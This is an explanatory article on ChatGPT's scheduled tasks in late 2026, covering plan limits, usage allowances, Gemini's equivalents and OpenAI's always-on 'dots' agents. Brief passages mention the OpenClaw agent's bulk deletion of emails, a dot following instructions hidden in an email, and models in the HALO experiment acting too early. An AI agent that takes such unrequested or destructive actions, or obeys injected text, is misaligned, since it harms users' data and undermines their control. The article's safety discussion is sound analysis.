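The table shows the limits in OpenAI's help article at the end of November 2026, along with US prices. Plus costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three versions of Pro. OpenAI set the Go price in January 2026, and CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing* listed the same price in October.

| Plan | US price a month | Active tasks | Most timed runs a day | Event-triggered tasks |
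|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Go | $8 | 3 | 72, if Go allows hourly runs | No |
| Plus | $20 | 5 | 120 | Yes |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | 15 | 360 | Yes |
| Business | $25 a person, or $125 for a Premium seat | 10 | 240 | Yes |
| Edu | The school pays | 10 | 240 | If an administrator allows them |
| Enterprise | By quotation | 15 | 360 | If an administrator allows them |

On the paid plans, each task can run once an hour, or up to 24 times a day. Event-triggered runs have separate caps. Companies that pay for Business annually pay less, at $20 for a Standard seat and $100 for a Premium seat, according to OpenAI.

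All three Pro plans have the same limit, so the $500 plan offers no more tasks than the $100 one. Plus subscribers can now have five tasks, down from ten in the January 2025 beta. In the forum thread *Feature Request*, a Plus subscriber asked OpenAI to raise the limit to at least ten, saying that occasional reminders and monitoring soon use up five tasks and that Pro is "a large price jump". The cheapest Pro plan costs five times as much as Plus and allows three times as many tasks. A Business seat costs $5 more than Plus and allows ten tasks, but OpenAI sells that plan only to teams of two or more.

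A subscriber who reaches the five-task limit can combine several jobs into one task. For example, one task could check the weather, the day's meetings and a parcel every morning. However, the results all arrive at once, and if the task pauses, all three checks stop.

The plan may also affect how well a task works. In October 2026, OpenAI gave Free and Go accounts GPT-6 Luna for ordinary chats and gave Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says only that scheduled tasks support "eligible" models. If they use the same models as chats, a Free user and a Plus user with identical instructions could get different judgements about whether a change is worth reporting.

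### When the usage allowance runs out first

A Plus subscriber may not be able to make all 120 runs a day, because most plans also have an allowance for computing use. According to OpenAI's help article, a completed run of a monitoring task can use this allowance "even when it does not post an update", because the model has still done the work. An hourly task that finds one change a month could therefore use the allowance about 720 times to produce a single message.

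The allowance changed in December 2026. According to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers now have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Longer jobs and more advanced models use more of it. Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the new allowance's size.

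Older estimates give some idea of how much the choice of model matters. In a help article on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages to that model in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. Five hourly tasks would run 25 times in that period. If each run used as much as one message, the tasks would need about 56% to 500% of the Astra allowance but at most about 7% of the Luna allowance. The estimates are for Work and Codex, so a reminder or a quick inbox check could use quite a different amount.

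OpenAI expects most people to wait for their allowance to reset no more often than before. But TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, published on 1 December, described Plus subscribers using up their five-hour allowance very quickly, including one who lost a quarter of it in seven minutes. TechRadar also reported that a change in how OpenAI counts GPT-6.2 use could make people reach their limit up to 40% faster. Scheduled tasks share this allowance, although the complaints weren't about them, so a morning of programming in Codex could leave too little for a task due at noon. OpenAI doesn't explain whether such a task would run late, run on a smaller model or not run at all.

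Chats in Instant, ChatGPT's quickest mode, don't count toward the allowance. OpenAI hasn't said whether that exemption covers scheduled runs. Subscribers can get a rough answer by checking the "Usage" page in their settings before and after selecting "Run now" on a task. If the task uses a lot, OpenAI advises running it less often or pausing it. Buying credits may not help, because they apply only to certain features, such as Work and Codex.

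Free users are less likely to have this problem because they have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, and can make only three timed runs a day.

### Why the feature started on paid plans

OpenAI hasn't explained why it kept the June update from free users. The most obvious possible reason is cost, since a scheduled task uses computing power every time it runs, whether or not anyone reads the result.

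Suppose each run costs OpenAI one cent, which is an invented figure. A Plus subscriber who pays $20 a month and has five hourly tasks would make 3,600 runs in 30 days, costing OpenAI $36. A free user with three daily tasks would make 90 runs, costing 90 cents. Few subscribers will use every run, so Plus could still be profitable, but offering hourly tasks to hundreds of millions of free accounts could cost much more than offering daily ones.

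In August 2026, 9to5Mac quoted an OpenAI engineering lead who said that a related limit, the five-hour limit on Plus, helped to "smoothen the load on our compute". That explains why OpenAI limits use over short periods and fits with giving free users broad windows, but it doesn't explain the paywall.

Advertising may have influenced the decision too. OpenAI shows ads to some Free and Go users, and a task that runs while the user is away presumably earns no ad revenue. But a notification may bring the user back to ChatGPT, where they could see an ad, so advertising also gives OpenAI a reason to offer some free tasks.

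The other likely reason is that people will pay for convenience. They can already ask ChatGPT for the news each morning, so they would be paying not to have to remember. OpenAI has often given new features to its highest-paying customers first. It opened Finances to Pro subscribers in May 2026, to Plus in June, and to Free and Go in October. But free users in the United States could use the Health feature from its first day in July.

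By August, OpenAI may have been able to afford scheduled tasks on free accounts. That month it removed the limit on those accounts' text chats, which by then ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. If Luna was cheap enough for unlimited chats, three extra runs a day would have added little to the cost. OpenAI didn't connect the two changes, so this is only a guess from the timing.

### Paying for something a phone does free

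A fixed reminder such as "Call the dentist" is a weak reason to pay for scheduled tasks, because phones already include reminders that are free and less likely to fail. On the Free plan, it also takes up one of three slots that could go to something a phone can't do.

The objection is much weaker for tasks that involve reading, such as checking a council's website for changes. Each run costs money, so it seems reasonable to offer daily runs for free and charge for hourly ones. Around April 2026, an Android Authority reviewer suggested a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini, with a free version that limited how often actions could run. The reviewer also mentioned Zapier, which automates jobs across apps, as a way to do some of this without a Google subscription.

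The limit on active tasks is harder to justify by cost. Plus allows five hourly inbox checks, which run 43,800 times a year in total, but not six yearly birthday reminders, which run only six times. OpenAI now has a token allowance, which follows cost far more closely, so the low task limit on Plus looks more like a way to make Pro attractive. It may also stop people from building up tasks they have forgotten about.

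### Scheduling in Google Gemini

Google's closest equivalent, scheduled actions in Gemini chats, also started on paid plans. Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025) reported that users needed a Google AI Pro or Ultra subscription, or a qualifying Workspace plan from an employer or school. Free users still didn't have the feature around April 2026. The Gemini limits below are those 9to5Google reported when Google released the feature widely in mid-2025.

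| | ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Gemini scheduled actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan needed | Any, including Free | Google AI Pro or Ultra, or some Workspace plans |
| Active tasks | 3 to 15 | 10 |
| Shortest interval | One hour, or one day on Free | One day |
| Timing | Exact on paid plans, a window on Free | Within an hour of the chosen time |
| Must the computer be on? | Only if the task needs files stored there | No |

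Based on these figures, ChatGPT is the better choice for someone who doesn't want to pay or who needs a check more than once a day. A Gemini subscriber can schedule eight daily summaries, which is more than ChatGPT Plus allows.

Gemini's actions can run while the user is offline. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that the user may then be unable to stop Gemini from completing an unintended task, though Gemini may ask for confirmation before some tasks that use the web browser.

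Google has a separate scheduling system in Gemini Spark, which Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes as a personal agent for ongoing work, such as clearing out an inbox or following a news story. Spark allows up to 50 active schedules, more than three times as many as ChatGPT Pro. Google seems to control the cost with a usage limit. *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists reaching that limit as one reason a schedule might not run, so a user with 50 schedules can't count on all of them running.

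## How a scheduled task differs from an always-on agent

A scheduled task carries out an instruction the user has written, then waits for its next run. An always-on agent has a goal and works out the next steps between conversations. OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called dots, at its developer conference, DevDay, on 29 September 2026.

Each dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, according to the launch text quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026). Users can message or call their dot in ChatGPT and reach the same one in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each user started with one dot, though OpenAI expects people to manage several eventually.

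OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes how a dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

### Who can have a dot

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, to Business Premium users, and to Enterprise workspaces whose administrators turned them on. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was starting small because dots use a lot of computing power and a limited release would show how people used them.

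On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide at no extra cost, and to the European countries it had left out. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, told Ortiz that more efficient models made the expansion possible. The rollout is gradual, and personal subscribers must be at least 18. Free and Go accounts don't have dots, and Ahmed gave The Verge no timetable for free users, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

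Dots have been on by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces since 18 November, though administrators can opt out. Oddly, event-triggered tasks are off by default in the same kinds of workspace, even though they do far less on their own. An employee whose administrator has changed neither setting could therefore have a dot but couldn't set up a task that summarises each email from one client.

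### Who chooses the work, and what starts it

| | Scheduled task | Event-triggered task | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the work? | The user, in the saved prompt | The user, in the prompt and condition | The user sets goals, and the dot chooses steps and looks for other ways to help |
| What starts it? | The clock | An event in a connected app, such as a new email | A message from the user, or the dot's own background work |
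| What carries over between runs? | The task's chat and, in some tasks, ChatGPT's memory | Much the same | ChatGPT's memory at first, then the dot's own memories and the user's feedback |
| What may it do without asking? | Whatever the app permissions allow | The same | Read-only research, and other actions that the user's rules and permissions allow |

The most important difference, shown in the first row of the table, is that users have to think of a scheduled task before ChatGPT can do it. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* instead tells users to provide a goal and some context, and the dot can then keep making progress between conversations. For example, a user might ask for help preparing a presentation without specifying which customer feedback to read or when to update the slides.

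The model behind an always-on agent can stop between runs. Software has to start it each time, so a dot presumably also depends on timers, incoming events and unfinished jobs. The user sets the timer or picks the event for a scheduled task and can see it on the Scheduled page, while a dot's system can decide when to check again.

Scheduled tasks and dots differ less clearly in memory. The suggested replacement for Pulse is an ordinary scheduled task that reads past chats and saved memories. A dot also learns how the user likes to work, which could change how it handles later jobs. This makes a dot harder to replace. Thesis9 reports that when a user deletes a dot, OpenAI starts deleting its saved memories, and that a new dot doesn't inherit the old one's context. A user can recreate a scheduled task from a copy of its prompt, though the new task would lack anything the old one had picked up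 from earlier runs.

Even people who automate a lot of their work may not see the difference at once. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, already had recurring tasks and an AI system with access to documents, email and a calendar, and struggled to see what was new after reading OpenAI's announcement several times. Using a dot for a few days suggested to Hoeijmakers that the difference was a move from conversations to responsibilities.

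### Read-only research and the check before an action

OpenAI lets dots look for ways to help without being asked, but limits the tools they can use while looking. The company says this background research uses only read-only tools, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). These tools can open a bill or search a website, but can't send an email or change a file.

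In the internet bill example, a dot could read this month's bill, compare it with the last one and look up cheaper offers, all without asking. It would then have to tell the user what it had found. Switching provider would be an action, and different safeguards apply to actions.

One is a set of Custom Rules, which let the user block certain actions or require approval for them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes "a separate check before dots act". A second check makes sense because a model that has misinterpreted a request, or followed an instruction hidden in an email, may not detect the problem in its own plan. In July, OpenAI had announced a similar feature for ChatGPT Work, called Auto-review. It said that its most advanced models examined important actions involving connected tools before they happened, partly to prevent unauthorised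 sharing of sensitive information. The check on dots may work in the same way.

Some actions require the user's involvement whatever the rules allow, and Keverenge gives changing a password as an example. Eligible Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can let a dot check out on supported shopping sites through ChatGPT Wallet, but OpenAI says the subscriber must approve every purchase.

The read-only limit prevents a dot from cancelling a contract while it is only gathering information. It protects privacy less, because even a web search can reveal something about the user. If a dot looked up treatments after reading a hospital letter, it would change nothing in the user's accounts, but it would still send the search terms to another service unless OpenAI prevented this.

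No independent tests appear to have measured how often the separate check stops a bad action. Users who want a firm limit can set a Custom Rule or leave the app unconnected.

### Three cases

In a scheduled task such as "Remind me at 9 a.m. to call the dentist," the user has chosen the time, the subject and the action, so the model only has to word the message. A dot given the same request would have just as little to decide. It could also offer to book the appointment, but that would be more than a reminder.

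Suppose a task runs every day at nine with the instruction "find anything useful to me". It is still a scheduled task, since it starts at a set time and stops after posting a result. But the user has chosen little except the time, so the model has to decide where to look, what counts as useful and how much to report. If the task can read the user's email and calendar, it does much the same job as a dot's unprompted research.

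Such a task could even have more freedom to act than a dot. If the user added "and deal with it" and chose "Allow all actions" for an app that offers that setting, the task might reply to an email without asking, while a dot with a Custom Rule requiring approval for every email would have to wait for that approval.

Finally, a user might tell a dot, "At eight each morning, open the council's page for my neighbour's planning application and tell me if there is a decision. Don't do anything else." The user has chosen the page, the time, the condition and the response, so the model only has to judge whether the text on the page amounts to a decision. It would make the same judgement in a monitoring task with the same wording, and the dot's cloud computer and thousands of possible apps add nothing to this job.

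They do add some risk. The dot may have other goals and connected accounts, and "Don't do anything else" is only an instruction. A scheduled task with no connected apps can't email the neighbour by mistake, so it is the better choice for a job this narrow.

The user's instruction is therefore a better guide than the product's name to how much the system will decide. The instruction can specify when to look, what to look at, what counts as a result and what to do about it. A user who is uneasy about a dot's freedom can reduce it by specifying these things, while moving a vague instruction to the Scheduled page would leave most of them open.

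### Should an assistant help before anyone asks?

OpenAI's case for dots is that some of the most valuable help comes before the user asks for it. Its launch text describes "the magic of dots" as finished work that arrives "sometimes before you even think to ask". The television refund is a good example, because few people keep checking the price of something they have already bought. A scheduled task could check the price every day, but only if the buyer thought to set one up.

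In the same example, someone who never thought about a refund probably never wrote a rule about refunds, so a general permission would have to cover a situation they hadn't considered. OpenAI's version avoids this by having the dot ask before it files the request.

Requiring the user's approval doesn't prevent every unwelcome intrusion. Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot waits for approval before ordering. The user controls the purchase, but the dot has already read the calendar and interrupted on its own initiative. Some people would welcome the suggestion, and others would find it intrusive even though they could ignore it.

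Interruptions may also add up. With invented figures, a dot that checks 50 things once a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of the checks would send about 15 needless messages in a 30-day month. A task that checks one page a day at the same error rate would send about one every 100 days. In the HALO experiment, models left to decide when to help often acted too early, which gives some reason for concern. But the experiment didn't test dots, which can also learn from a user's feedback in ways a short experiment wouldn't capture.

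In *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, Karo (2026) thinks dots make AI agents easy for beginners, but objects that they hide their reasoning, which may get in the way of learning. Hidden reasoning also makes mistakes harder to trace. When a scheduled task produces a strange result, the user can often find the cause by rereading the prompt, but there may be no such prompt if a dot chose the job.

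OpenAI's answer is Activity View, where users can watch a dot's work and redirect it. Thesis9 reports that in December OpenAI was still rolling out a view of what the dot is doing, has done and is watching. This should help users stop a job that has gone wrong, but it only partly answers Karo, because a list of actions doesn't show why the dot chose them.

Other critics worry about what a dot might do. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026), Engadget's report on the launch, has the sarcastic summary "Sure, seems safe." The summary gives no reason for doubt, but the OpenClaw agent's bulk deletion of emails gives some grounds for it. OpenAI's Custom Rules and separate check should make such accidents less likely, if they work when the model makes a mistake.

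The objection about access to private data is the hardest to answer. A dot with access to email and a web browser appears to have the same "lethal trifecta" that Willison saw in ChatGPT Work, and it can look through the data without being asked. OpenAI says each dot has a protected workspace. With the user's approval, a dot can fill in a login saved in a password manager, and Wallet hides the card details from both the dot and the shop. These measures protect passwords and payment cards, but a dot still has to read someone's email to sort it.

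Even so, early users seem to like dots. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reported using one "more and more" within days. Ortiz wrote that the launch had generally been well received. These reactions are decent evidence that people find dots useful, but a few days or weeks of use can't show how often an agent takes a harmful action or leaks data.

Unprompted help is easiest to justify when the dot only makes a suggestion and the user could easily have missed the opportunity. It is harder to justify when the dot acts on its own, especially if the action is hard to undo. A reasonable way to start is to connect one or two apps, require approval for any change, and loosen the rules only after the suggestions prove useful.

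### The Scheduled page in December 2026

Scheduled tasks still existed alongside dots in early December 2026. OpenAI's help article still listed their limits at the end of November, and Thesis9 treated them as separate from dots on 3 December.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have renamed the Scheduled page either. Its September release notes refer to "automations", but it was already using both terms in July. That month's announcement of ChatGPT Work showed a "Scheduled" item in the desktop app's menu and included a sample prompt that began "Create an automation". The company was evidently using "automation" as a general word for work that runs by itself.

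Free and Go users can't have a dot, so scheduled tasks are still their only way to have ChatGPT run something later. Plus and Pro subscribers can use both, but OpenAI limits how much work a dot can do each day, which is a practical reason to keep simple jobs as tasks. Once a Plus subscriber's dot reaches the limit, it can still chat but can't start new tasks in other threads until the limit resets. OpenAI has raised this limit temporarily and may lower it again.

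It is less clear whether a dot uses the scheduled task system for its own regular checks. A user can find out by asking a dot to check something every morning and looking for a new entry on the Scheduled page. This matters when someone wants to stop everything, for example before a holiday. Thesis9 warns that pausing a dot may leave separate scheduled tasks and jobs in Work and Codex running, so the user may have to pause those too.
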